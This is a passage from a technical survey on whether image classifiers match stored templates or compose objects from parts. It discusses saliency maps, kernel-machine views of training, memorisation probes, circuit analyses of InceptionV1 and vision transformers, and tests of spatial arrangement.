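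In this example f(x) equals the larger of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The network has two templates, and the better match determines the score, which is what most people would understand by template matching. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that a whole network works this way if no layer after the first has negative weights, but ordinary networks have many. If we make both outgoing weights in the example negative, the score becomes the smaller of the two differences. At (3, 1) the network then uses the worse match, the template (−1, 1), and gets −2, although the other template would have given 2.

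Balestriero and Baraniuk describe networks in general as performing hierarchical, greedy template matching. Each unit takes the larger of its options given the previous layer's output, whether or not that gives the best match for the network as a whole.

### The template is a saliency map

Since A[x] stays the same throughout a region, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel is simply row c of A[x]:

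∇ₓ s_c(x) = A[x]_c

Backpropagation can compute this gradient in one pass. The simplest kind of saliency map is this gradient displayed as an image, so for these networks the map is the template. Subtracting A[x]_c · x from the score gives the offset.

In a network with curved activation functions, any change in the picture, however small, changes the gradient. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) has value 0.88 and slope 0.105 at u = 2. Following that slope to u = 3 gives 0.99, but the true value is 0.95. A saliency map of such a network therefore only approximates its behaviour near the picture.

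With ReLU, the map is exact until some unit switches on or off. Going by the gradient at (3, 1) in the example, lowering the first pixel by 3 would take the score from 2 to −1. The actual score at (0, 1) is 1, because the first unit switches off and the second switches on. Removing a cow or a patch of grass from a photograph is a large change that will usually switch many units on or off, so, as with TCAV, we can't tell from the gradient what the removal would do. We therefore need separate tests of whether saliency maps reveal shortcuts in practice.

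The templates can also be hard to interpret. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed a network's templates for "plane", "ship" and "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane. They noted that some templates resembled an aeroplane or its negative, but that templates may look rather incoherent even when the inner product is largest for the right class.

### How much the offset matters

An image of the template leaves out B[x]. To see how much that matters, Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They trained it with and without biases, and with and without batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using averages over a batch of examples. They then classified the test images once with the full score and once with only the template part, A[x]x.

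| Trained with | MNIST, full score | MNIST, template only | CIFAR-10, full score | CIFAR-10, template only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.4% | 99.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases | 99.4% | 99.4% | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalisation | 67.9% | 67.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Both | 99.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 34.6% |

Balestriero and Baraniuk take the first row as confirmation of their interpretation. It is weaker than it looks.

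A network trained without biases or batch normalisation has B[x] = 0 for every picture, so its template score equals its score. The 76.0% result shows that such a network can classify photographs without an offset, but it doesn't show that the network compares them with anything it has stored.

In practice, the last row means that anyone who looks only at the saliency map of such a network misses much of what decides its answer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 34.6% when the researchers left out the bias term. This term depends on which hidden units are on, so it can carry evidence about the picture rather than only a fixed preference for some classes.

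### Templates that copy the training images

Balestriero and Baraniuk also worked out which templates would be best for the training set. They imagine a network so flexible that it can choose its templates separately for every training picture, subject to a limit α on their total size. Each picture x_n has length one, and there are C classes. The loss is then lowest when the templates are

- for the correct class, +√((C − 1)α/C) x_n
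- for every other class, −√(α/(C(C − 1))) x_n

With ten classes and α = 1, one template is about 0.95 x_n and the other nine are about −0.11 x_n, so all ten are scaled copies of the training picture x_n. This happens because, among all templates of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as the picture has the largest inner product with it. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the templates collinear because they lie on one line.

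Real networks tended in this direction. On MNIST, the templates for wrong classes were closer to being negatives of the correct one in larger networks. But the angle between templates is an unreliable measure. Adding the same pattern to all ten templates would change the angles, but it would shift all ten scores by the same amount, so the network's answer would stay the same.

The proposition also assumes that the network can choose templates separately for each picture, which is what someone looking for memorisation would want to find out. Such a network has no need to share anything between pictures, whereas a real one must produce all its templates from the same weights. Collinear templates are also not necessarily good for new pictures. When Balestriero and Baraniuk penalised overlap between the final layer's weight vectors for different classes, pushing them towards right angles, test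 accuracy improved.

### Stored whole or assembled from parts

The formula A[x]x + B[x] holds for every network of this type, even one with random weights, so it can't be used to distinguish a network that memorises from one that composes. Two invented networks show what the formula leaves out.

The first is a lookup table. Suppose that every picture has length one and that the inner product of any two different training pictures is below 0.9. The network has one hidden unit for each training picture x_i, which computes max(0, x_i · x − 0.9). When the network receives a training picture, only that picture's unit is on, and the template is a multiple of the picture. If a new picture doesn't closely resemble any training picture, every unit is off.

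The second network has ten hidden units that detect parts, such as a head or a tail. Its template for a picture is a weighted sum of the patterns whose units are on. Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible on-off combinations, so the network can produce up to 1,024 templates from ten stored patterns. If a familiar head appears with a tail that never accompanied it in training, the network assembles a template it has not used before.

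Both networks match templates in Balestriero and Baraniuk's sense, and for both the saliency map is exact. They differ in whether they store their templates for each example or assemble them from parts that many examples share. (This second network only adds up evidence for parts. Checking how the parts are arranged takes more.)

### Are all trained networks stores of examples?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that every network trained by gradient descent stores its training examples and matches new inputs against them. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. Each training step adds multiples of training pictures to the template, so the finished template is a weighted sum of them, Σ a_i x_i. Leaving out the bias, the score of a new picture x is Σ a_i (x_i · x), so each training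 picture contributes more to the score if it resembles the new picture.

A kernel machine has the same form, but replaces the inner product with some other measure of similarity K, called the kernel:

y(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b

Domingos derives such a formula for deep networks by following the output for one input x through training. A small step of size ε changes that output by

−ε Σ L′_i ∇_w y(x) · ∇_w y(x_i)

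Here L′_i is the rate at which the loss rises with the output for training example i, and ∇_w y(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for x. If x and x_i depend on the same weights in the same way, a step that corrects the answer for x_i also shifts the answer for x. Adding up all the steps, in the limit where they become infinitely small, gives the path kernel:

K(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇_w y(x) · ∇_w y(x_i) dt

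Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. He thinks this explains why networks can fail on inputs far from anything in their training data.

He acknowledges that his weights a_i depend on the new input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine learns one weight for each training example and uses it for every input. Here a_i is an average of −L′_i over training, weighted toward moments when x_i was more similar to x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret. They point out that the network's rate of change at any one moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

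Domingos also notes that L′_i can go inside the kernel instead, which makes every a_i equal to −1. But L′_i belongs to only one of the two inputs, so the similarity of x to x_i would no longer equal that of x_i to x. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, require this symmetry in their definition of a kernel. They also find that the steps used in real training are large enough to introduce significant error into the formula.

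Bell and colleagues' own version of Domingos's theorem is exact for training steps of finite size, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input. In general, it expresses the trained network as a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. For classifiers, they reduce the sum to a single machine by treating the log-probabilities as the network's output, which keeps the loss derivatives constant.

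But even an exact theorem would not show that networks compare pictures with stored pictures, because the path kernel need not measure how alike two inputs look. In Domingos's example of a sine wave, the peaks are all close together under the path kernel, however far apart they are on the axis. Similarly, if a network composes images from parts, two photographs that look different could be similar under its kernel because they contain the same parts.

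The kernel is also partly a product of training. In the idealised case of an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed and the network learns no features. One participant in the discussion of the online post *NTK GP models of neural nets can't learn features* describes this result as undisputed. But *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) reports that in networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes rapidly at the start of training and, within three or four passes through the data, outperforms the initial kernel by a factor of 3. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) describes a small network trained to tell whether a point lay inside a disc. During training, patterns that followed the edge of the disc appeared among the strongest components of its kernel. These findings are hard to reconcile with Domingos's claim that deep learning relies on predefined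 features. A network may "match examples" using a notion of similarity it learned during training.

Courtois and colleagues nevertheless found some support for Domingos's view. In simple tasks, their networks worked well and the kernel helped to explain the predictions. In harder tasks, such as recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on examples too different from those in training, as Domingos would expect. However, a network that had learned to combine parts by an incomplete rule could fail on the same examples.

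### Prototype networks

Some networks compare inputs with stored examples by design. A prototype network has a list of vectors, called prototypes, in one of its later layers. For each prototype, it measures how close the activation vector at every position in the picture comes, and keeps the closest match. It then adds up these matches with learned weights to score each class. In a common design, training also replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a real training picture, so a researcher can show which patch of which training picture the network used for comparison, such as a horn or the edge of a hoof.

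Comparing image patches with stored prototypes makes the last step of the computation much easier to follow, but the earlier layers, which determine which patches count as close, remain as opaque as before. Two patches can have similar activations without looking alike to a person, and a prototype taken from a cow photograph may be a patch of grass. Many prototype networks also keep the closest match regardless of its position, so they would still classify an image of a cow as a cow if its pieces were shuffled.

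### What networks do when they can only memorise

Researchers can study memorisation by giving a network a task it can only learn by memorising. They assign each training picture a label at random and keep those labels fixed. In the best-known result of this kind, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that modern networks can reach 100% training accuracy on random labels (cited in Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*). This shows that the networks have enough capacity to memorise, but not that they use it that way when the labels are real.

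A network that memorises its training labels can still represent simple properties of the images in an early layer, rather than acting as a lookup table throughout. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained a standard image classifier on photographs of textures, once with true labels and once with random ones. They used linear probes to predict simple properties of the pictures from an early layer. For one measure of texture, the error was 0.08 with true labels and 0.10 with random ones. For the amount of cyan, the error was lower with random labels (0.03) than with true ones (0.07).

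The differences grew with depth. In a network with six hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, random labels made no difference to how well the first layer encoded a digit's area, but they increasingly affected the later layers. Graziani and colleagues suggest that early layers learn simple concepts which later layers use to build the random mapping. If so, finding detectors for colour or texture in a network says little about whether it has memorised its answers. When half the labels were random, the network fitted the true ones earlier. (In a phenomenon known as grokking, the order is different, and good performance on new examples comes long after the network has fitted its training data.)

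Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested a more specific version of the template hypothesis. If a memorising network gave each new picture the label of the closest training picture, and all networks measured closeness in the same way, then networks with the same random labels should agree on new pictures. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different starting weights, and did the same with true labels and with images made of random pixels. To measure disagreement, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

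H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)

Here p_m is the list of label probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average of these lists, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities, and high if each gives a high probability to a different label.

The networks trained on random labels agreed with each other almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, they disagreed more and more as training went on, even as they became more confident. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets of pictures. The networks trained on random labels therefore did not share a rule such as "copy the label of the nearest training picture". Each could still have followed such a rule with its own measure of closeness, shaped by its starting weights.

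The same paper contains a surprise about how networks store arbitrary labels. One might expect that the number of times a network has to see a picture before it remembers the label would stay the same or rise as the dataset grows. It fell. The number of passes through the data needed for 95% training accuracy followed the curve

t(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of training pictures. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000. On this curve, a network needs about 59 passes for 3,125 pictures but only 36 for all 50,000.

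Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not learn arbitrary associations independently of one another. Part of the effect may simply come from a fixed start-up period in training, which a larger dataset spreads over more pictures. The value of b was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, and if each update used 128 pictures, as in their first experiment, b corresponds to roughly 600 updates in every case. They also tried increasing the batch size and learning rate with the size of the dataset, which kept the number of updates per pass about the same. The advantage of larger datasets persisted for random labels but disappeared for random pixels at the larger sizes. Attri and Guth say that they have not identified the mechanism.

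### Looking for memorisation inside a network

Networks trained on real labels are harder to judge, because a correct answer on a training picture could come from memory or from a general rule. Becker and colleagues describe Vitaly Feldman's definition, under which a network has memorised an example if it gets the label right only when that example was in the training data. Testing this directly means retraining without the example, which takes a lot of computation for large networks, so a sign of memorisation in the activations would be useful.

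*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) studies diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by removing noise. According to the paper, activations are "spiky", with high variance, for samples the model has stored, and more balanced for samples it generalises to. The lookup table above would behave similarly, since a stored picture switches on only one unit.

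Becker and colleagues' own method works for classifiers. They give every training picture a second, random label and train a linear probe to predict it from the activations of one layer. The network trains only on the true labels. In a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the probe on the last layer learned to predict the random label for about 70% of ImageNet's training pictures, even though there were 100,000 different labels.

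This is close to Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes, but they treated success on random labels as a sign that the probe had memorised, whereas Becker and colleagues treat it as a sign that the network had memorised. In support of Becker and colleagues' reading, a new head trained on the activations of an untrained network failed, and heads attached after the first layer of the trained network scored nearly zero. But the size of the head also matters, since it grows with the number of random labels, and changing that number changed the head's accuracy.

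The result shows that the last layer encodes enough detail to tell individual training pictures apart. A network could encode that much detail without having stored anything about those particular pictures. One could test this by training a head on random labels for pictures the network had never seen. If the head did equally well, the layer would be good at distinguishing pictures in general, and the 70% would not be evidence of memorisation in Feldman's sense.

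Becker and colleagues also penalised the network whenever the head succeeded. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. When they drew new random labels after every pass, so that there was nothing to memorise, the penalty brought no such gain. When they penalised only the last layer, heads on layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting the random labels, so some of the memorisation seems to have moved to those layers. Penalising all the layers prevented this, but test accuracy no longer improved.

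On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suspect that the amount of data explains the difference. The fewer examples a class has, the more likely they are to share features by chance that don't belong to the class. Preventing a network from memorising individual pictures could then push it to rely on these spurious correlations.

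Their further experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The penalty helped on reduced versions of ImageNet only when a large share of the data remained. It helped considerably when they deliberately mislabelled some training pictures, which a network can fit only by memorising them. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few pictures, the network could no longer recognise those classes once the penalty had suppressed memorisation.

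## Does an image network build objects out of parts?

The network with ten part detectors in the last section was a made-up example. Anyone who thinks a real image classifier works that way is claiming up to three things: that it has detectors for parts, that it computes its object detectors from them, and that its answer depends on how the parts are arranged.

Network Dissection can show that a unit responds to wheels, but the network's car unit may not use that unit's output and may respond to shiny paint instead. To show that wheels contribute, a researcher has to find a connection from the wheel unit to the car unit, then silence the wheel unit and see whether the car unit's activation falls. That still wouldn't show whether the wheels have to be underneath the car. Testing this means keeping the parts the same and changing only their positions.

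### A car detector with wheels at the bottom

The best-known example of an object detector built from part detectors comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, by reading its weights one connection at a time. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight in the bottom row raises the later unit's activation when the earlier unit is active slightly further down in the picture, and a negative weight lowers it.

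One unit in a fairly late layer responds to cars. It receives input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and its weights favour windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom.

An invented unit with only two positions shows how weights can encode an arrangement. Suppose it computes

max(0, window_top − window_bottom + wheel_bottom − wheel_top − 1)

where each input is 1 if the part is there and 0 if it isn't. A car the right way up gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An upside-down car gives −3, which the unit turns into 0. Wheels at the bottom without any windows also give 0, so this unit needs both parts in the right places. The final −1 is responsible for the "both". Without it, the wheels alone would give 1 and the whole car 2, and the unit would simply add up the evidence.

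This is still template matching, because the unit takes an inner product with a stored pattern. But the pattern's entries correspond to parts rather than pixels, so one template fits every car whose wheels and windows the earlier units can detect.

Olah and colleagues also describe a more elaborate circuit for dog heads. It spans three layers, with one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. A unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the network could have detected dog heads from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They add that some connections bypass the two pathways, so jumbled parts may still have some effect.

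Researchers can test an interpretation like this by predicting what will happen when they edit the circuit's weights, then checking the result. In a similar test, the team set all the weights for curve detectors by hand according to their own explanation, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. They left the editing test for dog heads to a later article and report no such test for the car unit. The weights therefore show that InceptionV1 has a car detector that combines parts in a sensible arrangement, but not how much the network's accuracy on cars depends on it.

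In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over several units that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. This is called superposition, and it makes the network harder to interpret, because a researcher who looked only at that layer would find units that respond to both dogs and cars.

### Formulas with "and", "or" and "not"

Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, developed an automatic way to describe units that respond to several things. Their program searches for a logical formula rather than the single concept that Network Dissection looks for. It starts from single concepts and repeatedly extends the formulas with further concepts using "and", "or" and "not", keeping the ten with the highest intersection over union each time, until the formulas reach a maximum length. For one unit, "water" scored 0.14, "water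 or river" 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" 0.16.

They tried this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. The average score was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. One unit looked like a bullring detector when the program could use only one concept. Longer formulas showed that it responded to sports grounds in general, apart from football fields, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.17. We should expect some improvement, because a search that allows long formulas can still choose a short one. Even at 0.099, the mask and the formula overlap on less than a tenth of the area they cover together.

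Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 31% to at least some unrelated things.

An "or" can therefore mean several things. In "operating room or castle or bathroom", it describes a mixed unit, in which unrelated features share one activation and nothing is composed. In the dog circuit, an "or" over left-facing and right-facing heads helps the network recognise dogs whichever way they face. An "or" can also stand in for a missing word. The pictures for one unit show that it responds to vertical rails. The labelled collection had no name for these, so the unit's formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", which looks like a mixture without the pictures.

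The "and" in these formulas is also limited. The program compares formulas with masks pixel by pixel, so "wheel and window" would match hardly any pixels, because few belong to both a wheel and a window. The formulas can express "water that is not blue" but not "a wheel below a window". Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for future work. The description of the unit is compositional, but it reveals little about how the network computes the unit's activation.

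The descriptions are nevertheless good enough to predict some mistakes. The unit for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the score for "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", and so did the answers of other networks trained on the same collection. A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", although this didn't work on every network. Mu and Andreas call these edited pictures copy-paste adversarial examples. The paper gives only a handful, as illustrations, and they warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

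Mu and Andreas also applied the search to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence. Adding "nobody but" to "the ladies are cooking" made the network answer that the sentences contradicted each other, though neither sentence followed from or contradicted the other. In the image network, units with better-fitting formulas tended to be active when the network was right (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, this relationship was reversed (−0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that a short formula about individual words is too simple for the task, so a unit that fits one well is probably a shortcut.

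### The Visual Concept Connectome

Reading weights by hand is slow, and a formula describes only one unit at a time. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis set out to map a class's concepts and the connections between them automatically, without labelled parts. Their method has three steps.

1. Run pictures of one class through the network and group positions with similar activations into regions. Start with the last layer under study, then divide its regions further using the activations of the layer before, and so on.
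2. Cut out the regions, run each through the network without its surroundings, and sort the regions from each layer into clusters with similar activations. Each cluster is a concept.
3. Calculate the strength of the connection between concepts in different layers.

The third step extends TCAV from class scores to concepts in later layers. The researchers train a concept activation vector for the earlier concept, say "wheel". For each image region that belongs to the later concept, they then calculate whether a tiny step in the "wheel" direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept's cluster. The strength of the connection is the share of regions for which it would. Like a TCAV score, it measures how often the step has this effect, not how large the effect is.

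When VGG16, an older convolutional network, processes images of tow trucks, its eighth layer has separate concepts for wheels and asphalt, and both contribute to a "wheel on the road" concept in the ninth. In the last layer, Kowal and colleagues found one concept for tow trucks and another for the surroundings, including roads, trees, people and the car being towed. Both strongly influenced the network's answer. The network does seem to combine simpler concepts into more complex ones, but it uses background features such as asphalt as readily as parts of the truck such as wheels.

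The evidence is better for the concepts than for the connections. To test the concepts, the researchers suppressed one at random in each of four layers and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. To test the connections, they averaged the strengths along all paths from a concept to the class. The regions for concepts with stronger paths tended to score higher for the class when shown on their own. But this is only a correlation. A wheel could raise the score for "tow truck" and have a strong path through "wheel on the road" even if most of its effect took some other route.

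The maps also suggest a difference between older and newer networks. In the last two layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, more than half of the tow-truck concepts captured mainly background, while a transformer had only one such concept. This comparison covers only one class, though. Across 50 classes, both kinds of network ended with about two concepts per class, typically one for the object and one for the background.

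### Reading circuits from a vision transformer

A vision transformer keeps a vector of activations for each patch of the picture. In every layer, a step called attention moves information between patches. Then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each patch's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors, so each layer's output remains available to later layers.

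Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, read circuits from such networks with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts its output. It has to do this with a few active features, so its features have to account for what the MLP does and not only for what its activations contain. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs:

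z^l = φ(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{l′ ≤ l} W_dec^{l′→l} z^{l′}

Here x^l is the input to the MLP in layer l, z^l lists the feature activations, and ŷ^l is the predicted MLP output. The function φ sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. Chen and colleagues used 6,144 features per layer.

Each feature has a direction that it detects and directions that it writes. To find out how strongly a feature s can affect a later feature t, Chen and colleagues add up everything that s writes in the layers between them and take the inner product with the direction that t detects:

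w(s→t) = (Σ_l W_dec^{s,l}) · W_enc^t

This edge weight depends only on the transcoder's weights, so nobody has to run a picture through the network to calculate it. But it can be large for two features that are hardly ever active together. Because the directions share a limited space, some overlap by accident. The researchers therefore multiply the weight by how often both features are active:

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) × w(s→t)

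An edge weight of 2 between features that are active together once in a thousand cases becomes 0.002. A weight of 0.5 between features that are active together once in ten cases becomes 0.05, which is 25 times as large. The correction makes the resulting circuit depend on the collection of pictures used to count the joint activations. Chen and colleagues describe the circuit as independent of the input, but this is true only in the sense that it doesn't depend on any one picture. A collection with more school buses would give more weight to the edges between school bus features.

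For a circuit that explains a single picture, they instead multiply the activation of s by the rate at which the activation of t changes with s, add up the results across all patches, and remove the less influential features and edges. On a picture of a school bus, the circuit for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, starts with colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid". These lead to "wheels" and "windows", and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". The labels are based on the pictures that activate each feature most strongly, so the usual doubts about such names apply.

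To test the general circuits, Chen and colleagues took the ten concepts with the largest edge weights for a class, replaced their activations with averages, and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. They compared this with other ways of choosing concepts. DINO is a transformer trained without labels, and the last column shows results for a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Concepts ablated | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
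|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Largest w | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Largest ŵ | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

CLIP's fall from 0.60 to 0.22 is large for so few concepts, but the effect on DINO was much smaller. Using the reweighted edges identified more important concepts than using either ingredient alone.

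The random row is a weak comparison. Only a few concepts are active on any picture, so ablating randomly chosen ones usually has little effect. Another experiment in the paper drew its random concepts from the highly activated ones, and ablating them cut accuracy on one group of bird photographs from 0.48 to 0.22. The row for concepts that are often active together is a fairer baseline, and the circuit still clearly beats it for all three networks.

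The test shows that the chosen concepts matter, but not that they act through the edges in the circuit. Ablating "wheels" would lower accuracy on school buses even if "wheels" affected the answer by a route that bypassed the "school bus" feature. To test the edge itself, one would have to ablate "wheels", hold the other routes fixed, and measure the activation of "school bus".

Chen and colleagues come closer to this by building circuits from individual pictures and combining them for each class. They ablate everything outside a circuit and measure how much of the class score remains. On CLIP, transcoder circuits did 24.4% better on average than circuits made with sparse autoencoders. This result supports the circuit as a whole, but a circuit could contain all the right features and still have some wrong edges.

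These results don't show whether the wheels have to be below the windows. Chen and colleagues add up the results for all patches, so wheels anywhere in the picture become a single node. Their transcoder also imitates only the MLPs, which process one patch at a time, and they acknowledge that it reflects attention only indirectly.

### Many parts together or any of several small sets

Networks can also differ in how many parts they need. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, cite an earlier experiment that hid a random half of each ImageNet picture. The transformer DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy, while ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%. To investigate such differences, Jiang and colleagues divided each picture into a grid of 49 patches. They then searched for minimal sets of patches that, with the rest blurred,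 gave the network at least 90% of the confidence in its answer that it had with the full picture. A picture usually has several such sets.

They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the reduced sets that still gave at least half of the original confidence. The table shows averages per picture for some of the networks. "Distilled" means that a convolutional network served as the transformer's teacher during training.

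| Network | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Reduced sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50 with newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The distilled transformer needs fewer patches to be confident, and more sets of patches are sufficient, but its confidence drops quickly when a set loses a patch. Jiang and colleagues call this disjunctive, because any one of several small combinations is enough. Swin-T needs more patches to be fully confident and loses confidence gradually as they are removed, which they call compositional.

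They use "compositional" differently from the rest of this discussion. They compare the gradual pattern to a linear sum and the sudden one to logical "and" and "or". The invented car unit that needed wheels and windows together would therefore count as less compositional than the version that added them up.

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design principles from transformers, has thousands of reduced sets, which suggests that attention isn't the cause of the high counts. Jiang and colleagues changed the designs of ConvNeXt and Swin-T one element at a time. Shrinking the area of the image that each step combines information from lowered the number of reduced sets by about 40%. Switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation then lowered it by almost 80%, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin-T. None of these changes reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

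Larger minimal sets can raise the count because they have more subsets. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of six has 62. But in ConvNeXt the switch left the number of minimal sets at 9.3 and hardly changed their average size, from 6.6 to 6.5 patches, so the normalisation must have affected how the network responds to incomplete sets.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, whereas layer normalisation rescales the units of a layer together. Jiang and colleagues found that with batch normalisation, a few units in the last block of ConvNeXt had much higher activations than the rest. They suggest that these units largely determine the network's answer. If so, hiding the patch that activates one of them would greatly reduce the network's confidence. Normalisation doesn't explain every difference between networks, however, since distillation cut DeiT-S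 from 2,408 reduced sets to 468 although both versions use layer normalisation.

The networks also differ in which parts of a picture they use. When Jiang and colleagues showed the other networks only the regions that an older convolutional network relied on most, they all did well. The older networks did less well with the regions that ConvNeXt relied on. The older networks seem to use a narrower range of features, most of which the newer ones use too.

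These are averages over 5,000 pictures, and any of the networks can show either pattern on a given picture. The patches are squares on a grid, so one may contain half a wheel and some road. Since every visible patch stays in its place, with a blurred version of the picture around it, the experiment doesn't test whether the arrangement of the patches matters.

### Does the arrangement matter?

Good accuracy on ImageNet does not require a network to use the arrangement of large parts, as Brendel and Bethge's network of separately scored patches showed. For class c, this network, called BagNet, computes

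s_c(x) = (1/N) Σ_p g_c(x_p)

where x_p is the patch of 33 by 33 pixels at position p, g_c is the evidence for the class in that patch, and N is the number of patches. A sum is the same in any order, so moving the patches around can't change the score. Only the arrangement of details inside a patch can make a difference.

An ordinary network might behave like a BagNet without being designed that way. One can test this by cutting photographs into square tiles, shuffling the tiles and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy hardly changes, the network doesn't need any arrangement larger than a tile. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because cutting also splits parts, and shuffling creates edges between tiles that were not in the original picture.

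Even a BagNet, which ignores the order of its patches, could fail this test. Suppose it scores a patch at every possible position in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. When the photograph is cut into four quarters, about 69% of the patches still lie entirely within one tile. With sixteen tiles, only 25% do and the rest straddle a seam, so the network could lose most of its accuracy. A shuffling test therefore needs a BagNet alongside the network under study, to show how much damage the cuts alone do.

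A better test uses pictures that look natural in both arrangements. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make pairs of such pictures, in which the same pieces form a different object in each arrangement. A network that only added up the evidence in each piece would give both pictures the same answer, so it could be right about at most one of them.

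The paper measures this ability in 86 trained networks with its Configural Shape Score. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor the usual measure of whether a network relies on shape or texture fully explained the differences in this score. A network can thus rely more on shape than on texture and still be poor at using the overall configuration. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tasks that depend on shape.

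A good score is still not evidence that a network builds objects out of parts, because a network that compared pictures with templates of whole objects would also be sensitive to arrangement. The whole-cow templates in the first section, for example, failed on a cow in shuffled pieces. *Visual Anagrams* acknowledges that it tests configurations of whole objects and does not directly probe composition from parts. The diffusion model also limits which arrangements the test can include.

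Another approach is to build the arrangement of parts into a network and see what improves. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the final layers of three convolutional networks with an explicit model of parts and their positions. The parts are clusters of activation vectors, which correspond to things like the side of a school bus or the top of a bicycle wheel. For each class, the model has several layouts of these parts, roughly one for each pose of the object. It also estimates which areas of the object are blocked from view, so that it can base its answer on the visible parts.

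These networks were much better than the originals at recognising partly hidden objects. The originals remained weaker even when their training pictures included a lot of occlusion. This suggests that ordinary convolutional networks of that generation did not learn an equally good model of parts by themselves. But the new final layers both model the layout of the parts and detect whatever covers them, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to layout.

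The anagram study found that, in networks that learn to use arrangement without such help, a high score depends on long-range interactions in the intermediate layers. The evidence came from disabling parts of the attention mechanism and comparing the networks' internal representations. Attention carries out these interactions in a vision transformer, so a circuit that explains them would have to include attention and track positions, which Chen and colleagues' circuits do not.

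## Does a language model combine steps or recall whole patterns?

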